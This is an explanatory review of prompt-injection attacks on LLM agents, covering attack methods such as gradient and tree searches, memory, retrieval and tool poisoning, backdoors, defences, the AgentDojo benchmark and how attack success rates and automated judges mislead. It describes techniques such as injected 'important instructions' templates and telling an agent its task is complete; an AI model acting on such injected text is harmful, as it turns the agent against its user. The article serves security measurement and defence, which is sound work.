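# Attacks on LLM agents: what reviews and re-tests show about success rates and the risk that defences leave

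## LLM agents, the attacks on them and the defences

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent is an LLM with tools, such as a mail client, file store, web browser or command line, so it can carry out a task over several steps rather than only reply as a chatbot does. An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and whoever wrote that text can try to redirect the agent by putting instructions in it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. They measure it with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal, and judge a defence by how much it lowers the ASR. Published rates range from near zero to near 100%, partly because studies test different agents, kinds of attacker and defences.

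### The agent's loop

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a hybrid of ordinary software and a model. The ordinary software is mostly a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt, written by the developer, and a request from the user. It may fetch background documents from a database, and it may write out some reasoning. Then it generates a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a calendar search for 26 May. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next step. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another call.

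*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) includes the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." Suppose this sentence appears in a document that a user asks an e-mail assistant to summarise. The assistant should treat it as content to mention in the summary. If the user had asked the assistant to do whatever the document requires, the same sentence would be a legitimate instruction. Only the user's request distinguishes the two cases. An attacker who plants such a sentence hopes that the agent will act on it when it should only report it.

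Prompt injection works because of how software presents text to a model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that the software flattens the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens (word fragments), with special markers to show where the system prompt, the user's request and each tool result begin. Only those markers separate the user's request from a stranger's e-mail. The same model processes both, and developers have trained it to follow instructions.

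Developers publish rankings of whose instructions a model should follow. In the several rankings that *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises, the model maker's hard rules come first, then system prompts, then the user's message, while web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files and tool outputs have no authority. But training instils such a ranking imperfectly, and no part of the model's architecture enforces it.

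Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers learned to stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that language models offer no such separation. It suggests thinking of them as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with real authority that an outsider can trick into using it on the outsider's behalf. Prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, according to an NCSC passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. If so, any defence should be judged by how many attacks still get through.

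### Injection, jailbreaks and poisoning

An injection is indirect when the attacker's text sits in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a calendar entry or an e-mail. The user is innocent and usually unaware of the attack. Some authors call the result agent hijacking, including staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). In a direct injection, the text arrives in the user's own message. Either the attacker is the user and wants to override the developer's instructions, or the attacker controls part of an otherwise harmless message.

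Jailbreaks differ from injections, though papers often test both together. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) define a jailbreak as a user working against the intent of the model's designer, typically to obtain forbidden content, and an injection as a third party working against the intent of the user. Damianakis and Psounis instead define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's safety training and an injection as any attack in which the attacker's text overrides someone else's instructions, so the categories overlap. Under their definitions, a user who gets a translation tool to write program code has carried out only an injection, while a user who gets a model with no system prompt to produce forbidden content has carried out only a jailbreak, because there were no instructions to override.

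A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces text it is meant to refuse, but an injection against an agent usually has to make the agent call a particular tool with the correct arguments, and sometimes make several such calls in a row. A 90% jailbreak rate is therefore poor evidence of how often an attacker could hijack an email agent that runs on the same model.

Reviews also tabulate attacks that enter by other routes. Memory poisoning plants instructions or false facts in the notes that an agent keeps between sessions. An ordinary injection acts when the agent retrieves it during one task, while a stored one can act in any later session that loads the memory, a difference that *Bad Memory* (2026) compares to a known distinction in web security. Chang and colleagues point out that text from an untrusted stranger may also look like trusted guidance when it returns from memory. Retrieval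 poisoning plants documents in the database that the agent consults. Tool poisoning hides instructions in the name or description of a third-party tool, or malicious code in the tool itself. A backdoor is a fault that an attacker builds into the model, for instance by tampering with its training data, and it stays dormant until a trigger appears.

Kim and colleagues class backdoors and direct tampering with memory as attacks by an internal adversary, the strongest and least practical assumption in their scheme. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) has one table that lists success rates of 50% or more for an indirect injection, 90% for retrieval poisoning and 100% for a backdoor. The backdoor reached 100% mostly because its attacker started inside the model, so the higher rate does not make backdoors the bigger danger to an e-mail assistant.

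### How attackers produce the text

The simplest method is a hand-written template with a slot for the attacker's goal. An attacker can also have another language model write the text from a description of what tends to work. Wang and colleagues call both methods heuristic, along with encodings that hide an instruction from filters or human readers. They contrast these with optimisation, in which a program searches for text that works. Nasr and colleagues describe the search as a loop that proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates how it proposes new ones.

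Gradient search needs the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts from a string of tokens, calculates which substitutions should make the desired reply more probable, tries the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting text tends to be gibberish around a readable goal. Nasr and colleagues note that a standard run takes many queries, 512 at each of 500 steps, to optimise 20 tokens. Companies keep the weights of most commercial models secret, so an attacker has to optimise the text on another model and hope that it also works on the target.

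Evolutionary and sampling searches need only the target's answers. They keep a pool of candidates, vary the ones that came closest and drop the others. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses language models for most of this work. One model writes candidates, another scores how far the agent complied, and the program abandons unpromising branches. Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model to write better attacks by rewarding it whenever a candidate succeeds and adjusting its weights. This takes more computation than a simple search, but the attacker still does not need the target's weights.

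Hofer and colleagues ran GCG and TAP on the same 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. Against Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, TAP reached an ASR of 45.2% and GCG only 24.1%, although GCG needs more access to the model. They attribute the gap to GCG's instability at practical amounts of computing. Against OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, TAP's ASR was about 5%, and text optimised on the small models did not transfer. The choice of attacking model also mattered, since more capable models wrote better injections and safety-trained ones sometimes refused to write any. The strength of the attack can therefore vary widely between papers that report using "an automated attack".

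Nasr and colleagues added a competition with more than 500 participants to their automated attacks because, they argued, human experts still routinely outperform automated methods.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker responds to the defence. A static attack is a text fixed in advance and reused against every target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text after seeing how a particular model or defence behaves. Any of the methods can be static or adaptive. For example, an attacker can use a program to optimise a string once and then reuse it for years, or rewrite a template by hand after every failure.

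### Where a defence can intervene

Wang and colleagues sort defences by the place where they act: on the text, on the model, or on the execution of tool calls.

Text-level defences do not change the model. Filters check incoming content and remove or flag suspected injections, using either a small, fast classifier or a slower language model. Another defence marks untrusted passages with delimiters and instructs the model to ignore commands inside them, as in the published scheme Spotlighting. Reminders, or "prompt sandwiching", repeat the user's request after each tool result. All of these are cheap and easy to add, but they depend on the wording and formatting of the text, which an attacker can change most easily. An overly strict filter also removes material that the user's task requires.

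Some model-level defences, such as StruQ and SecAlign, train the model on examples of injections so that it learns to disregard them. Other defences leave the weights unchanged and monitor the model's internal signals while it runs. Attention Tracker, for example, monitors attention, the weighting that a model gives to earlier parts of its context as it generates the next token. It flags the input when attention shifts from the developer's instructions towards the injected text. Both approaches need access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet does not normally have.

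Execution-level defences restrict what the agent can do, whatever it has read. Permission rules check each tool call against a policy. Information-flow tracking labels all data as trusted or untrusted, carries the labels from step to step, and blocks a sensitive action if untrusted data influenced it. In isolated planning, a model plans the steps from the user's request alone, before it has seen any outside text, and a separate component that cannot alter the plan reads that text. CaMeL is the system of this type that other papers cite most readily.

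*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple defence in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads anything untrusted. An agent asked to summarise e-mail keeps the tool for reading mail but gives up the one for sending it, so it can't follow an injected instruction to message a stranger. This cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 7.5%. The defence fails when later steps of a task depend on what the agent finds in earlier ones, or when the tools for the task are also enough for the attack, which was true of 17% of the test cases. Choosing tools in advance also doesn't help if the attacker only wants to bias an answer, for example by getting one hotel recommended over the others.

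Wang and colleagues extend the objection about planning. Real users often tell an agent to follow a configuration file or to act on whatever a message requires. Most tests contain no such tasks, because the user's prompt specifies everything. A defence that cuts the agent off from outside instructions will therefore look safe and useful on those tests, but may be useless in real use.

The names of the groups are not standard. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses three groups (filter-based, prompt-level and system-level), but it splits training methods between the last two. It classes teaching a model to rank messages by privilege as prompt-level, and teaching it to ignore the data channel as system-level. An average for "system-level defences" in one paper may therefore cover different defences from an average for "execution-level defences" in another.

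### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

Most of the figures researchers quote for agents come from AgentDojo or something built on it. Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at ETH Zurich, released it in 2024 as a set of four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Together they have 74 tools, which work on dummy data. Each environment has user tasks, such as finding out who else is coming to a networking event, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals. Some injection tasks are trivial, such as sending a greeting to an unknown address, while others involve moving money or leaking a security code.

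Each scenario pairs a user task with an injection task from the same environment, and every possible pair is included. The workspace environment had 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which made 240 scenarios, and the four environments had 629 in total. During a test, the attacker's text appears in places where outsiders could plausibly write, such as the body of an e-mail or a hotel review. Ordinary code then inspects the state of the environment to check, for example, whether a message was sent or money was moved. The designers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

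For LLM agents, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of scenarios in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and AgentDojo measures it with and without an attack. The residual success rate is the ASR with a defence switched on, for a stated attacker and number of tries.

The number of scenarios in AgentDojo has grown. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a re-implementation for a testing framework, lists 14 injection tasks for the workspace environment in version 1.2.1, up from 6 in the first release. This brings the total number of scenarios for the four original environments above 900. Additions by the US government's testers, published as the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, probably account for much of the growth. Two papers that both report "ASR on AgentDojo" may therefore have run different sets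 of cases. The surrounding code also affects the results. For the same GPT-4o model and the same standard attack, Inspect Evals gives an attack success rate of 47.7% from the original leaderboard and 31.4% from its own run.

That standard attack, which papers call "important message" or "important instructions", is a hand-written template that presents the attacker's goal as something the agent has to do before the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it succeeded more often than three older templates, and that picking the best of the four for each scenario raised the success rate by about another 10 points. They warned that a fixed set of attacks is a poor test because a defence against one particular text is easy to build, and they intended others to keep adding new attacks.

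Many papers kept the old template instead, which can greatly understate how often attacks can succeed. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases in the workspace environment. The testers then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some user tasks and measuring them on others, and the best succeeded in 81% of cases.

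AgentDojo has smaller faults too. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that some injections overwrite information the user's task depends on. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill opens the file and finds the attacker's text in place of the bill. The agent can't complete that task under any defence, so measured utility under attack is lower than it should be. *AgentDyn* (2026) offers a similar sandbox whose tasks require the agent to revise its plan. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, which penalises defences that block all such instructions.

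Recent papers tend to compromise between coverage and cost. *SecPO* (2026), which presents a training method against injection, tests the standard template on every task in version 1.2.1 but limits adaptive attacks to 80 pairings, none from the banking environment.

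## How an attack success rate is calculated and what changes it

An ASR is a fraction, and two papers that print the same percentage may have divided by different things. Three versions are common:

- Per attempt: successful attempts divided by all attempts.
- Per scenario: scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, divided by all scenarios.
- Within k attempts: the same as per scenario, except that the attacker stops after k attempts at each one.

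A per-scenario rate is always a within-k rate, where k is the number of attempts the testers allowed. If they allowed only one attempt, all three versions of the rate are equal.

Suppose testers attack an e-mail agent in 20 scenarios and try each one 50 times. Of the 1,000 attempts, 30 succeed, spread across 12 scenarios. The ASR is 3% per attempt and 60% per scenario. Both figures are correct, and neither can be calculated from the other. With the same 3% per attempt, the per-scenario rate would be 5% if all 30 successes were in one scenario and 100% if every scenario had at least one.

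Testers who log every attempt can also calculate the ASR for fewer than 50 attempts. Suppose that six of the 12 scenarios with any successes had one each and the other six had four. Ten attempts picked at random from the 50 have a 20% chance of including the success in a scenario that had one, and about a 60% chance of including at least one success in a scenario that had four. Averaged over all 20 scenarios, the ASR within 10 attempts is about 24%. This method only works if the order of the attempts doesn't matter. If the attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are better, so the testers have to count the scenarios in which at least one of the first 10 attempts succeeded.

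Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because most published rates measure the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked. Their examples are jailbreaks, but the arithmetic is the same for injections. In one paper they examine, a jailbreak that varies the model's sampling settings scored 89%, while GCG, a gradient search, scored 31%. The testers took one reply per prompt for GCG. For the sampling jailbreak, they took 392, picked the most promising, and counted the prompt as broken if that reply succeeded. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

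Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment on two small Llama 2 models, with 49 replies per prompt at each setting. The single-reply rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings made replies more random. The added randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed but raised others from almost zero. A prompt whose success rate rises from 0% to 2% barely changes the average, but it will more often than not succeed at least once in 49 tries. The researchers also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to the smaller model and succeeded at least once with 83% of them. In an earlier large comparison, also with about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on that model and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable,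 but a jailbreak that does no better than 50 plain requests has not been shown to add much.

### Independence and the figures for Claude Opus 4.5

If every attempt has the same probability p of success and no attempt affects another, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the constructed example, where p = 3% and k = 50, this gives 78%. The measured rate was 60%, because the successes were concentrated in some scenarios and every attempt failed in eight others.

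Real figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 follow the same pattern. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) transcribes a chart from Anthropic's announcement of the model. The chart covers five models at three attempt budgets. The table compares the transcribed figures with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Model (all with extended reasoning) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, measured | 10 attempts, predicted | 100 attempts, measured | 100 attempts, predicted |
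|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | over 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99% |

All five models resist attacks better than the formula predicts, and the gap at 100 attempts is widest for Opus 4.5. The most likely reason is that some scenarios take far more attempts to break than others. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the Opus 4.5 scenarios and no chance in the other 37%, the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the measured figures. This two-group model is only a rough sketch. It gives 47% for Sonnet 4.5 at 10 attempts, where the measured rate was 41.9%, so the real differences between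 scenarios are probably more gradual. Using similar attacks would also produce this pattern, since a scenario that withstands one wording of a trick will tend to withstand other wordings.

If attempts at each scenario are independent, differences between scenarios can only make the measured rate lower than the formula's prediction, because repeated successes in the weak scenarios add nothing to the count. An attacker who improves with practice has the opposite effect, raising the measured rate. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor basis for extrapolation, and testers who want to know the success rate after 100 attempts have to make 100 attempts.

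The figures come from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the outside testing company Gray Swan ran it with 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Gray Swan took the attacks from a public arena where thousands of people had tried to break models, and selected those that had worked against several models. The attacks are therefore strong, but none were written for Opus 4.5. One chart in the card covers only indirect injections, and another adds direct injections and jailbreaks. The announcement's chart is titled "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", which could describe either. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi mentions the 4.7% just after saying that direct attacks still often worked, which hints that the figure comes from the combined chart.

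In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) wrongly attribute these numbers to indirect injections in coding environments by Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker. In the system card, Shade's success rate in coding is 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200 with extended reasoning, and 0.7% and 17.5% without it. A reader who took 63% for the coding result would think the model far weaker in that setting than the test found. Shade's success rates also rise much less over 200 attempts than they would if the attempts were independent, even though Shade revises its attacks as it goes. With independent attempts, 0.7% would rise to about 75%, rather than 17.5%.

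A chart caption can state an attempt budget even when the chart shows a rate per attempt rather than a within-k rate. In tests of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported a 1.4% success rate for Opus 4.5 with its newest safeguards. This is the rate per attempt, counting only injections that the agent encountered, and each bar of the chart represents about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. An average of 1.4 successes per 100 attempts could mean one success in nearly every environment or many successes in a few. Contests between human attackers use another unit, the submission.

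### What a measured zero can rule out

Some papers report that no attack succeeded. If the true success probability is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. Unless n is small, this bound is very close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. Zero successes in 30 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 10%, and zero in 300 with a rate of about 1%.

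The Opus 4.5 system card reports a success rate of zero for Shade against the model with extended reasoning in every computer-use scenario, even over 200 attempts and without extra safeguards. All the 200-attempt rates in that table are multiples of one fourteenth (28.6% is 4 out of 14, for example), so the test probably had only 14 scenarios. With zero successes out of 14, the true rate could still be as high as about 19%. Small numbers would also explain why safeguards appear to make the older Sonnet 4.5 worse over 200 attempts (92.9% with them, 85.7% without), since the difference is probably one scenario. Anthropic treats the zero as a sign that the test has become too easy and plans stronger attacks.

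Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, report a broader result, an ASR of 0% across 400 evaluations and 55 attack types. They tested two designs that use several models. In one, a coordinator model screens the user's message before the main model receives it. In the other, a guard model checks the main model's answer.

Only 200 of the 400 runs had a defence on. Of these, 100 tested a simple rule-based filter and 50 tested each of the two multi-agent designs. With zero successful attacks, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.5% for the 200 runs together and 6% for either multi-agent design alone. It would be 0.75% if all 400 runs were independent trials of a defence. It is unsurprising that no attack succeeded against the filter, because its patterns came from the same collection of attacks that the team tested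 it on.

The runs weren't independent either. Each multi-agent design had only 15 attack cases, so its 50 runs must include repeats, and a guard that catches an attack once will probably catch it again. The usual correction is an effective sample size, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of runs per attack and ρ measures how much repeats agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). For 50 runs, 15 cases and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 23 and the bound is about 13%. If repeats always agree, only the 15 distinct cases count and the bound is about 18%. Even those 15 are related, since the suite for the guard design covers just four kinds of attack. For the same reason, the full set of 55 attacks provides much less information than 400 independent ones would, however often the team repeats each attack. No design faced all 55, which is the total across three suites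 of 25, 15 and 15 cases.

Most of the attacks failed even with the defences off. Only 55 of 200 runs succeeded, including 25 of the 100 in the multi-agent suites. If the defended runs repeated the same attacks, only 25 of them tested whether the two designs can stop an injection that would otherwise work. The targets were ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, models from 2022 and 2023, which answered questions and had no tools to misuse. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the defence remain an open problem. The two designs may be good defences, but these results are weak evidence that they are.

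### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Duplicate attacks can mislead developers as well as readers. A common way to harden an agent is to run an automated attacker against it, collect every injection that works, and train the agent to resist them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this method in *PIPETTE*. In their experiment, the larger collection of working attacks produced the weaker defence, as Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (November 2026).

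He et al. ran two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 training tasks. Both attackers are language models trained with reinforcement learning. PISmith had an ASR of 68.75% and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer had an ASR of 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set of injections and attacked both copies with three methods not used in that training. The strongest method succeeded in 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger set and in 27.5% against the other copy.

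That is 19 of the 40 tasks against 11. The 95% margin of error on this 20-point gap is about 21 points either way, so chance alone could account for it. Zorz adds that the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups tested, which makes it more believable. The 40 tasks were picked because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so neither rate measures how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

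He and colleagues attribute part of the gap to mode collapse. An attacker rewarded for each success soon finds one trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, and repeats it. Both attackers include a term meant to encourage variety, but it measures differences in the text, so RL-Hammer satisfied it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. *AutoPI* (2026) finds that most work on automated injection explicitly aims for a high ASR with few queries and leaves variety of technique implicit.

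PIPETTE, the team's replacement, breaks successful attacks into reusable components and rewards the attacker more when a new success can't be explained by components it has already found. Fixed attacks succeeded against agents trained on the results less than 0.5% of the time on average. When attackers rewrote their injections over roughly 250 tries, the success rate ranged from 0% to 10% across the three models tested, over the same 40 weak spots. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 7% even for a model that scored 0%. A large count of blocked or discovered injections is not very informative until they are sorted by technique.

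### The attacker's knowledge and the choice of goals

The 0.5% and the 10% are results for the same training method under two kinds of attacker. He and colleagues also point out that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. In machine learning, an adaptive attacker is usually one who knows which defence is in place. In computer security, it is one who keeps interacting with the target and refines the attack. An attacker can fit either definition without fitting the other, and the two kinds can produce very different success rates.

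Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against a set of permissions, with a 7-billion-parameter model. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, compared with 2.6% for a template written by hand to exploit knowledge of the defence. The template was adaptive in the first sense, but no program optimised it against the target, and the lower figure mostly shows that one informed attempt can do worse than a fixed attack. Narisetty and colleagues call the result a single small data point and leave open how well optimised attacks would do.

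The ASR also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports an ASR of 0% for the later Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment and 78.6% in a graphical interface, both over 200 attempts and without safeguards.

An average also depends on which goals the testers include. On AgentDojo, an agent that will send a stranger a greeting but never money can have the same ASR as one that will send money but never a greeting. Gray Swan deliberately raises the rate by selecting attacks that transfer between models, as the PIPETTE team does by selecting weak tasks. This is sensible in a stress test but becomes a problem when someone compares the result with a rate from unselected cases.

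Sometimes the goals aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the 160 "harmful" requests behind the comparison of 17 jailbreaks. Between 31% and 52% of them, depending on the model, had worked without a jailbreak, partly because some were innocuous, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The original paper had reported that jailbreaks succeeded most often in this category against two GPT models. A high ASR there mostly measures how often a model answers requests that don't clearly break the policy.

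Chouldechova and colleagues say ASRs can be compared only if the studies measure similar quantities, with the same kind of attacker, goals and rule for counting a success, and each study measures its quantity accurately. Rerunning a test with more scenarios reduces random error but doesn't help meet either condition. Readers usually can't correct a mismatch afterwards because they would need logs of each attempt, and papers often define ASR ambiguously and don't publish the code used to calculate it.

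### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Testers have three main ways to judge whether an attack succeeded. The first is to match text, such as a stock refusal phrase or an exact tool call. This is easy but error-prone, since a model can refuse in words that aren't on the list, and an agent can send the secret to the right address with a slightly different subject line. The second is to inspect the state of the environment, as AgentDojo does. This is the most reliable method for agents, although it misses any harm that the designers didn't write a check for. The third is to have another model judge the result, which is often the only practical choice when the attacker's goal is a harmful text or a slanted recommendation.

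A judge makes two kinds of error, and they enter the reported rate in a simple way. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported ASR is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true ASR of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The reported ASR is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge more often misses successful attacks on the first and more often counts failed attacks as successes on the second. One team found a similar problem in practice when its judges often mistook a harmless habit of the model Claude 2.1 for compliance, an error that was rare with other models.

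Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 replies to harmful requests. One judge, a classifier trained for the job, caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. The other three were small general-purpose models given a short grading instruction. Between 81% and 94% of the replies they flagged were harmful, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. Gao's counts imply that the ASR for the same 596 replies would be about 45% with human judges, 53% with the classifier, and 36%, 8% or 3% with the general-purpose models. Gao did not tune the grading instruction or test large commercial models, which may well do better.

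The general models' verdicts were also easy to change. Adding one sentence of refusal before an unchanged harmful reply reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. Such additions had little effect on the classifier, but a gradient search that used its published weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more critical of trained judges. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues collected human labels for 6,642 replies that five attack methods had drawn from four open models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four established judges did little better than chance. This is partly because the team labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which removed the obvious refusals and left the hard cases. More worryingly, judges' errors can change how attacks rank. Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered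 copies of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful, had the highest reported ASR on one model but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

More attempts raise the chance that a judge wrongly records a success, just as they raise the chance of a real one. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts as successes, an attacker who fails all 50 attempts at a scenario still has about a 40% chance of being credited with a success. Best-of-N can use up to 10,000 attempts.

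Both papers suggest multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This corrects for false alarms but not missed successes, and it works only if the precision was measured on similar data, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when fewer attacks succeed. In Gao's set, almost half the replies were harmful, and the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If only 2% of attacks succeeded, as might happen with a good defence, the same classifier would report an ASR of nearly 18%. Multiplying by 0.835, its precision on Gao's set, would bring that down to 15%, still more than seven times the real rate.

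These experiments concern chatbot replies. Agent tests can avoid most of these grading problems by checking whether the agent took a specific action, such as sending an e-mail, but some still rely on a model to grade the results. Anthropic used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade the attacks in its browser test, and describes that grader as prone to false alarms but very unlikely to miss a successful attack. If so, the true success rate for Opus 4.5 is probably somewhat lower than the reported 1.4%.

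## Reviews that collect figures from published papers

A success rate copied from a paper means little without its unit, the number of attempts allowed, the attacker and the judge. Reviews of attacks on LLM agents seldom include those details. Of five large reviews, three mainly count and classify papers and collect few success rates. The other two tabulate success rates but do little to help readers compare them.

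Ferrag and colleagues catalogue threats to agents and to the protocols that connect them. Wang and colleagues cover only prompt injection, while Kim and colleagues cover the security of the whole agent, including its memory and tools. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection and sorts papers by the stage of the agent's loop at which an attack or defence acts. The fifth review, also from 2026, covers prompt injection against AI coding assistants.

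| Review | How it found papers | Period | Papers | What it takes from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrag and colleagues | No methods section | Rates from 2023 to 2025 | Over 30 attack techniques | Attack types, defences, eight success rates |
| Wang and colleagues | Manual Google Scholar search, five queries | To 20 October 2025 | 78: 37 on attacks, 41 on defences | How attackers write the text, what access they need, where defences act and what they cost |
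| Kim and colleagues | Four groups of keywords, leading conferences preferred | 2023 to October 2025 | 128: 51 attack methods, 60 defence methods, 17 others | Attack routes, risks, types of defence |
| Ling and colleagues | Six databases, suggestions from a language model, citation trails | January 2023 to 27 April 2026 | 247 | Stage of the loop, threat, defence, benchmark, metric |
| Coding-assistant review | 183 search results cut to 78 | 2021 to 2026 | 78 | Attack techniques, defences, bypass rates |

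The two totals of 78 are a coincidence, since the reviews cover different subjects and periods.

### What each review lets in

Wang and colleagues stopped searching in the same month as Kim and colleagues, but the two reviews cover different kinds of papers. Wang and colleagues exclude jailbreaks and general work on agent safety, but include injections against plain chatbots and single-purpose programs such as translators, because an attacker could also use those methods on an agent. Kim and colleagues exclude work on standalone models and include other threats to agents, such as malicious tools. The 37 attack papers in one review are therefore not a subset of the 51 in the other, and neither number is a count of known attacks on agents.

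A catalogue of techniques can reasonably include attacks on chatbots, but they would distort a collection of success rates for agents, since hijacking an agent's tool calls is usually harder than attacking a chatbot.

Ling and colleagues use stricter criteria. A paper must be mainly about security and involve something specific to agents, such as tool use, planning or lasting memory. One of their most common reasons for excluding a paper is that it deals with prompt injection in general and involves no agent. A paper about training a chatbot to keep instructions apart from data would therefore qualify for Wang and colleagues' review but normally not for Ling and colleagues'.

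New papers also appear faster than reviewers can cover them. Ling and colleagues, whose search ended in April 2026, found 3 papers from 2023, 42 from 2024, 121 from 2025 and 81 from the first four months of 2026. About a third of these papers appeared after the two earlier reviews had stopped searching.

### How far a reader can check the selection

Medical researchers have a reporting standard for reviews called PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses). Under it, authors are expected to publish their search terms, account for every record from the first search to the final selection, and explain how they judged the risk of bias in each study.

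Ling and colleagues include a "PRISMA-style" table of their selection. It lists 275 records, 25 removed as irrelevant, 251 kept and four duplicates merged, which leaves 247. The subtraction is off by one, since 275 minus 25 is 250, but this hardly matters for the results. A larger problem is that the table starts with the records that reached a detailed check, and the team did not keep full counts of what each database returned before then. Readers can examine why a paper failed the detailed check, but they can't rerun the search to see what it missed. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the counts are missing and decline to reconstruct them.

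They also used a language model, GPT-5.4 with web search, to suggest papers and alternative search terms. People checked each suggestion and made the final decision on every paper. The team warns that the model may have favoured well-known benchmarks and papers that are easy to find online.

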